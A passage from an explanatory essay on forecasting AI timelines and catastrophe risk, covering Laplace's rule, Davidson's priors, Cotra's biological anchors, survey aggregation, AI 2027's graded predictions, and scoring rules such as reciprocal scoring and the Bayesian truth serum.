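A single risk figure also doesn't show how a decision would change the risk. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but this would be a terrible reason to stop preparing. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, think this limitation is partly why officials have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies.

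Calling a topic incalculable is itself a strong claim. A person might reasonably say they need better evidence before changing their estimate. A physicist might show that nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, which is a specific limit that others can check. But someone who says that nobody can predict anything about AGI because there are too many possibilities is claiming to know what every possible method could achieve, usually without proof. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake. They call their argument empirical, accept that it could change, and encourage forecasts of nearer milestones such as AI's economic effects.

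### Yudkowsky's refusal to name years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, objects to these numbers for a different reason. He thinks the danger is very high and that bad models make people worse at seeing it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the computation transformative AI might need with that of brains and evolution to estimate when it would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

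In his reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky asks readers to picture someone who calculates that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, that the smartest people have an IQ of about 190, and that the requirement will fall to their level in fifteen years. Listing reasons why the 200 might be too high or too low would not fix this calculation, because the number was invented. Yudkowsky would throw the whole model away so that it couldn't influence anyone. He thinks a long report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty makes matters worse, because readers trust it more.

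He also thinks naming particular years is harmful in itself. He worries that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and that timelines are bad for people's mental health. He advises people without inside knowledge to adopt plans that would work with two years' warning or less.

But Yudkowsky concedes that planning and acting give some futures more weight than others, and that his own behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. He has also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. So he does have a forecast, but he keeps it vague, which makes it hard to score. This is a real drawback, because if AI arrives in 2045, people will disagree about whether he was wrong.

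*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* treats the dispute as settled, with Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right. Progress since 2020 has made Cotra's dates look late, but transformative AI has not arrived, and her median is still more than 25 years away. The essay is more convincing when it argues that averaging several estimates reduces the error if each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but does not help if the method that produced them has no connection to the answer.

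### Giving a range

Some philosophers and statisticians think people don't have to choose between giving a single probability and giving none. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's belief can be a set of probabilities. Someone with very little evidence about an AI accident might say that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, without favouring any value in that range. This seems more honest than saying 2%, because it shows how little the person knows.

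A range is sometimes enough to decide whether to buy the $5 billion safeguard, which is worth buying if the probability is above 1%. A range of 2% to 10% justifies buying it, and a range of 0.1% to 0.5% does not. But a range of 0.1% to 10% includes the break-even point, so it doesn't settle the decision. A cautious minister could act on the highest value and buy, while one who thinks the state should spend only on proven dangers could act on the lowest and refuse. A minister who used the ordinary midpoint, 5.05%, would buy, but at the logarithmic midpoint, exactly 1%, buying and refusing are equally good. The evidence is the same in every case, and choosing a midpoint amounts to giving a single probability.

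The ends of a range need justification too. If a forecaster can't defend an estimate of 2%, it isn't obvious how they can defend a lower limit of 0.1% rather than 0.01%. In practice the limits are often the lowest and highest answers that respected people have given, so the range depends on whom the forecaster respects.

Toby Ord's broad timelines are different because he still uses one probability distribution, though a very wide one. In his essay for Forethought, his median for transformative AI is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives two reasons for being so unsure. First, well-informed people disagree, and a forecaster with a narrow distribution has to assume that almost none of them sees the matter more clearly. Second, most of those people are very unsure themselves. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every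 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Ord thinks that most of the harm comes from compressing such a distribution into one date. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts implies these chances by US presidential term:

| Current term | Next term | The one after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared 65% of the time. Ord also expects some ministers to hear that many dates are credible and pick whichever suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt.

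People can still make definite decisions when their forecast is a wide distribution. Ord recommends that governments put somewhat more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He also defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so there is about an 80% chance that the book won't be too late.

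A wide distribution isn't neutral, though, and people who try to be modest can make strong claims without noticing. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali insists that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probabilities out more, which in practice means expecting AGI later. Yudkowsky asks him about an extremely wide distribution with a median 50,000 years from now. It implies a chance of roughly 98% or 99% that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which sounds wildly overconfident. titotal gives an example of the opposite error, in which a man who knows nothing about volcanoes says there is a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

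### Planning without probabilities

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts mainly to decide which futures to prepare for. Defence planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war over Taiwan before working out how to respond. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter and whether anyone is ready. The RAND review proposes doing the same for AI, including futures in which AGI comes soon. (Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

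The review favours spending that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Other measures make sense only if AGI arrives at certain times, and governments should say so and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Two proposed triggers are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine the assumptions behind long timelines. The right signal also depends on the policy. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can do in tests, but they can base help for workers on actual job losses, provided they have built the programmes beforehand.

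Sarma and colleagues prefer that these triggers start a review rather than set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and policy didn't change much after any of these results. A review leaves room for judgement, but a government can also hold one and then do nothing.

A government can go further and choose a policy without using any probabilities. In one method, minimax regret, it works out how much worse each policy would do in each possible future than the best policy for that future. This difference is the policy's regret. The government then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the invented example below, costs include spending and damage, in billions of dollars, and regrets are in brackets.

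| | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 60 (0) | 40 (0) | 40 (30) | **30** |
| Wait | 150 (90) | 55 (15) | 10 (0) | **90** |

Preparing now is the safer choice because it would cost at most $30 billion more than necessary, while waiting could cost $90 billion more than necessary. People with very different forecasts of when AGI will arrive could accept this result because it doesn't require them to agree on a date.

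However, minimax regret ignores probabilities even when people have good ones. Suppose the government had strong evidence that the chances were 1% for 2030, 9% for 2040 and 90% for 2060. Preparing now would cost about $40 billion on average and waiting about $15 billion, but the government would still prepare now if it followed minimax regret.

The answer also depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose one more column covers a future in which AGI never arrives, where preparing costs $100 billion over the years and waiting costs nothing. The largest regret from preparing is then $100 billion and the largest from waiting is still $90 billion, so the government should wait to minimize its largest regret. Deciding whether "never" is plausible enough to include is a judgement about probability. The RAND approach has the same weakness, because planners have to decide which scenarios are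 plausible. The cost figures are also estimates, and may be no easier to defend than a probability.

### When to give a number, a range or neither

A number is most useful when it could change a decision and the forecaster can explain where it came from. It doesn't have to be precise. If every reasonable estimate of a risk is high enough to justify the cost of a safeguard, it makes little difference whether the published figure is 4% or 7%. Numbers are also useful when funders have to divide money among several dangers, or when someone will update the forecast regularly so that readers can follow the changes. Before publishing, a forecaster can ask for the estimate both as a percentage and as "1 in X". If the two answers are far apart, neither is ready to publish.

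A range is better when informed people disagree and the disagreement affects what to do. The forecaster should explain whether the range represents one person's uncertainty, as Ord's does, or several people's differing opinions, and should identify the decisions that would be the same anywhere in the range. If the range includes a decision's break-even point, the forecaster should say so and let whoever is accountable for the decision choose how cautious to be.

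Giving no number makes sense when the answer depends almost entirely on assumptions that nobody can test. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes having to estimate in 2015 how large the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter persuaded their bosses to leave the figure out, explained why in the introduction, and gave readers a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond in each case.

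Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare percentage for the risk of extinction from AI can't justify an expensive policy to the people who would have to bear its cost. But a government can publish a break-even point without giving a percentage for the risk itself. It can say, for example, that a safeguard is worth its price if the risk is above 1%, show how it calculated this, and invite critics to argue that the risk is lower.

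## Making an estimate from thin evidence

A forecaster can build an estimate in stages, starting with almost no evidence and then correcting for what the first attempt left out. Every stage needs inputs that nobody can measure, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the results as guesses in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But writing out the steps shows which guess affects the answer most.

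### Starting from the years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and takes the fraction of days with a sunrise. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

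Most people date AI research from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 12% chance within ten. Davidson (2021) rejects this answer in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

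Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance a sensible person would have given to success in the first year. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(1/*f* + *n*),

and the chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is *k*/(1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1). (The general version divides *n* by a second setting, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1, and this version uses 1.) With 70 failed years, the results are:

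| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

The seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI less than one might expect. The reduction is 41% for someone who started at 1/100, and only 7% for someone who started at 1/1000. People who think AGI is very unlikely soon "because researchers have been failing for decades" are therefore relying mostly on an initial assumption that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

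To choose *f*, Davidson uses four reference classes. The one he finds most informative is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. The second class is technologies that transformed work and society. He counts only two in history, which suggests a value below 1/130. The third is technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. It suggests a value below 1/100, because higher values would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about 1 in 170 solved per year, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in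 the middle. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort. If an attempt means a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the computation used to train the largest systems, recent years contain many more attempts than the 1960s did. Using his central inputs, Davidson estimates the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts research effort and 15% when he counts computation. He initially weights the three equally and assigns 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The 8% falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. His definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task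 as well as any human at no greater cost.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. This would be a serious problem for Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of success in the first decade if a trial lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month. Davidson avoids most of this problem by choosing *f* to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance within a century. If he switches from years to months, *f* gets smaller and the forecast barely changes.

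The larger weakness is that Davidson deliberately leaves out all specific evidence about current systems, so the formula would give the same answer today if the best AI program could only play draughts. A forecaster can add that evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is coming within ten years than if it isn't. A chance of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. If recent progress is three times as likely when AGI is near, the chance rises to about 8%, and if it is thirty times as likely, the chance rises to about 45%. Two people who agree on everything in Davidson's report can therefore still disagree widely about the next decade if they weigh recent progress differently.

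### Allowing for a flawed model

A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the case in which it is not:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe. A forecaster thinks the model is 90% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it were not. The corrected estimate is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.59%, almost six times the model's figure.

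About 85% of that estimate comes from the possibility that the model is flawed, so refining the 0.1% would be a waste of time. The 5% matters far more. Replacing it with 0.5% gives a total of 0.14%, and replacing it with 20% gives 2.1%. Ord and colleagues find this input the hardest to estimate, because the forecaster has to say what they would believe without their best argument. A figure like Davidson's, or the forecaster's own view before seeing the model, is a reasonable starting point.

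The correction matters most for very low estimates. In an example from *Probing the Improbable*, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is about one in a million. But if the AI model's estimate had been 10% instead of 0.1%, the same correction would only have changed it to 9.5%. Very high estimates need to be corrected downward, since a flaw in the argument for a near-certain catastrophe usually makes the catastrophe less likely.

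To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide the reasoning into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the theory, 96% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculation should be about 90% sure that all three are right.

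Long arguments are especially fragile. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk in the conclusion. The analysis did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed any other outcome. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years.

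Adding an independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are wrong. The safety case for a later collider had three. The first was that tiny black holes should evaporate. The second was that if they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them easier to rule out. The third was that if they can shed their charge, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. AI forecasters rarely have arguments this independent. Two models of AGI timelines may both assume that more computation reliably brings more ability, and both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

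### Combining several models

A forecaster with several models can give each a weight, average the results, and change the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Each implies a different chance that 64 years would pass without AGI.

| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI in 64 years | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
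|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

To get the new weights, the forecaster multiplies each starting weight by the chance in the third column and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the new weights, the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. With the starting weights it would have been 9.5%, because the most optimistic model would have kept its full weight after failing badly.

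Cotra's biological anchors method, which Yudkowsky wanted to discard, starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer would need to train a system capable of transforming the economy, and when someone could afford it. She used several comparisons because nobody knows which is right. They range from about 10²⁴ operations, based on what one brain computes between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, based on what all nervous systems computed over the course of evolution.

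Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, treats these anchors more as bounds than as a best guess. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so engineers should need no more computation than evolution used, and the date when they could afford that much is a rough latest date. The computation a human brain performs during childhood is a rough minimum. Developers have since trained systems with more than 10²⁴ operations without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against the smallest anchor as a prediction but is consistent with it as a lower bound. The upper bound is also uncertain, because growth in computing could stall, or transformative AI could require something other than more computation.

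To get a probability from bounds this far apart, a forecaster still has to weight the models. The example below combines Davidson's and Cotra's estimates for 2100 and reserves some weight for the possibility that neither method is any good.

| | Chance by 2100 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Cotra | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| None of these | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **50%** |

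The weights and the 50% are invented, and the total is rough because Davidson and Cotra forecast slightly different things. Davidson's 10% for impossible AGI is a definite prediction that AGI won't arrive, but "none of these" means only that both models are wrong, so that case still needs its own probability. This could be a survey result, such as the 80% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for its own AGI question. Any figure from 10% to 90% keeps the total between 42% and 58%. The split between the two models matters more. Moving 20 points of weight from Cotra to Davidson lowers the total to 38%, and moving them the other way raises it to 62%.

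### Choosing how to summarise the result

The same calculation can sound alarming or reassuring depending on which summary the forecaster publishes. The health economist Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps to a catastrophe caused by AGI that nobody controls. The average answers were:

- there are strong incentives to build and use AGI: 97.2%
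- safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive: 72.8%
- nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task: 62.5%
- AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage: 85.1%
- it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity: 57.0%
- this is an existential catastrophe: 87.2%

Each answer assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. Bates thinks this figure is misleading because it hides how much people disagree. He had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times.

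| Summary of the 5,000 results | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Median | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Share of results at 50% risk or more | about 5% |

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the average back to a probability. This method gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary mean does. Bates also concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

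Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, objected that 1.6% can't be the overall probability for anyone who accepts the essay's other results. The essay gives a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.66%. Another commenter gave a simpler case, in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. The overall chance is 25%, which makes the bet worth taking, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%, so someone who relied on it would decline.

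This criticism is right, and in fact the simulation can't lower the mean risk at all. When the computer picks the six answers independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from sampling noise. Bates's 18.7% doesn't disprove this because, as a commenter noticed, the "averages" in his survey results were geometric means of odds, and the ordinary averages would be lower. So the drop from 9.65% to 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of summary statistic. A geometric mean is a defensible way to combine several people's opinions, but most of Bates's 5,000 results mix answers from different people, so they don't represent anyone's opinion.

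Bates replied that he was not mainly arguing for any single summary, and that the spread should change how people act. He compared AI risk to buying a house in an area where houses have a 10% yearly chance of fire. A builder mentions that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, while the rest have about 1%. The buyer should first find out who did the wiring. If it was Smith, the buyer should rewire or sell; otherwise, there is little to do. This is a good reason to publish the distribution, but only when the spread reflects facts people can discover. In the AI survey, some of the spread may reflect choices people have yet to make, such as whether only careful companies can build AGI. In that case, the sensible response is to influence those choices.

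The structure of the model probably matters more than the choice between a mean and a median. Many people answer close to 50% when they are unsure. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the total is 1.6%. If there are instead six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 50% chance, the total is 98.4%. An equally unsure forecaster can therefore get either number, depending on whether the model requires all six things to go wrong or only one. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises step-by-step risk models on similar grounds, and argues that someone with no idea how the steps will turn out should put the risk higher than it first seems. It helps to rebuild the model the other way round before choosing between a mean and a median, to see how much the answer changes.

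### How past forecasts have turned out

Although forecasters can't check a probability of extinction, they can check how people using similar methods have done on resolved questions about AI. The early record is poor. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. If AI always seems about 20 years away, people may be choosing a date that is soon enough to be exciting but too distant for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong.

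Recent survey estimates are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT appeared between the surveys, so some change was reasonable, but a shift that large suggests that the original figure was based on little evidence.

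Good general forecasters have missed too. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, giving the forecast a Brier score of 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible. One miss could be bad luck, but it is a reason to be wary of very low probabilities for AI milestones.

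Other people expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would exist by the end of that year. Neither prediction came true. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the forecast for the best score by December on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 88%, but the actual best was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. An Epoch AI article, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, argues that overshooting isn't a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much. It also notes that people can expect fast progress on tests and still have long timelines if they think the tests are weak evidence of general ability.

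Daniel Kokotajlo and his collaborators have the most detailed public forecasting record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right, but US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy both came well before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. A co-author of his next scenario made that assessment. People also remember the 2021 story partly because it did well, while many less successful predictions from that year are forgotten.

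The next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and describes AI systems taking over coding and then improving themselves to superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that they made the story specific, and so less likely to come true, because a specific story is easier to learn from. The timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The story as a whole was always unlikely, so it makes more sense to ask how fast events are moving along its path than whether it is right.

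In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and his colleagues compared each prediction with what happened in 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
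| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders averaged. They averaged within categories first so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were also grading their own predictions, and many of the written ones they judged accurate were loosely worded or already true when the scenario came out. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* adds that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system is aligned (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

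Two of the errors illustrate model uncertainty. The original graph of how long a coding task AI could complete contained a mistake. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the faulty graph predicted, but 104% as fast as a corrected central path. AI Futures Project had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. It explains that it had not yet seen METR's randomised trial, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Its estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

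The graders then used the measured speed to adjust the forecast. The scenario had AI starting to take over coding in January 2027, 21 months after it was published. At 65% speed, that much progress takes about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Simply stretching the timeline assumes that progress will keep lagging at the same rate, which is doubtful in a scenario where AI speeds up its own development. The graders don't expect the evidence available by the end of 2026 to show with high confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

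## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked

When the outcome will not be known in time to score a forecast, an organiser can pay everyone a flat fee, but then a careless guess earns as much as a week of research. The organiser can instead score each answer against other people's answers. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of doing this.

The simplest way to score a forecast that cannot be checked is to pay two people when their answers match. The method comes from an online game in which two players label the same picture. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The better-informed player therefore has an incentive to hide what they know. Reciprocal scoring, the Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets all try to remove that incentive.

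### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong track records, dividing them into two separate teams, and paying each person for predicting the other team's median. If *f* is a person's forecast and *m* is the other team's median, the payment has the form

payment = *A* − *B*(*f* − *m*)²,

where the organiser chooses *A* and *B*. Suppose *A* is $100 and *B* is $2 per squared percentage point. The five members of team 2 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 4%. Three members of team 1 would earn:

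| | Forecast | Distance from 4% | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 3% | 1 point | $98 |
| Tom | 6% | 2 points | $92 |
| Ines | 10% | 6 points | $28 |

This calculation does not use the true risk. If Ines believes the risk is 10% and correctly expects the other team's median to be 4%, reporting 10% costs her $72. Reporting her own belief maximises her expected payment only if she expects the other team's median to match it.

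Karger and colleagues think a forecaster who has researched a question carefully will often expect other careful people to reach the same answer, because she has no better guide to their conclusions than her own. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three match. Matching on any of these answers is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the serious modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to produce the same answer, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

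That result depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the median rule, one diligent person can't move a lazy team's median, so everyone else could still answer 0 and be paid well. The organiser needs people to expect that most of the other team will do the work.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster cares partly about being right and partly about the prize. Her best forecast is

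*f* = (*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × the average forecast she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*),

where *α* is the weight she puts on the truth and *π* is the weight of the prize. The model assumes that each person gets independent, unbiased evidence and that nobody starts with any shared information about the answer. Her own evidence is then her best guess both of the truth and of what others will say, so she reports it.

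Private information is a harder case, since a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. The reply also fails for facts that nobody outside an AI company can see, because everyone's chance of finding them is close to zero.

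Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping team membership anonymous or using more than two teams. They can also pay outside judges to grade the written reasons, to discourage laziness.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people, after exclusions, to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another for the same prizes by matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better.

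| Group | People | Median error of best guesses | Median error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Participants under reciprocal scoring did as well on best guesses, the main measure, as those scored on outcomes, and both groups did better than the control group. The two groups with an incentive also spent longer on the survey, about 44 and 41 minutes, compared with 37 for the control group.

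Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse across the five percentiles (*p* = 0.03), but this measure is flawed. It adds the squared distances from the outcome to all five percentiles, so it favours narrow ranges even when they are unjustified. The group scored on outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions.

A more serious limitation, Lehmann points out, is that the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate expert panel instead of those of another team like their own. The panel competed for prizes based on real outcomes, so the two groups could not settle on the same convenient but wrong answer. The experiment shows that trying to match good forecasters can motivate people about as well as trying to match reality, but it doesn't show that two teams will stay accurate when each is paid only for predicting the other.

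For the second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of a dozen forecasters with strong records and gave them two weeks to predict US deaths from Covid-19. The forecasters gave a baseline, then new totals for 11 policies and two combinations of policies, assuming in each case that the government acted immediately. The difference between each new total and the baseline was the estimated effect, but nobody could ever observe the actual effect directly.

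The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to help very little that year.

Their baselines were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster can misjudge the total and still judge the differences well, so these errors don't prove that the estimated policy effects were wrong. But they show that two independent teams can agree closely and miss in the same direction, perhaps because both had read the same models and news stories.

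Later research gave the policy rankings mixed support. Like the forecasters, researchers concluded that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

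In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that can reward people for holding an unusual opinion. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Prelec called the method the Bayesian truth serum. It pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

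score = ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *a* Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ).

Here *k* is the person's answer, *x̄* is the actual share choosing an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y* is the person's own prediction. The second part rewards good predictions, and *a* is a positive number that sets how much they count.

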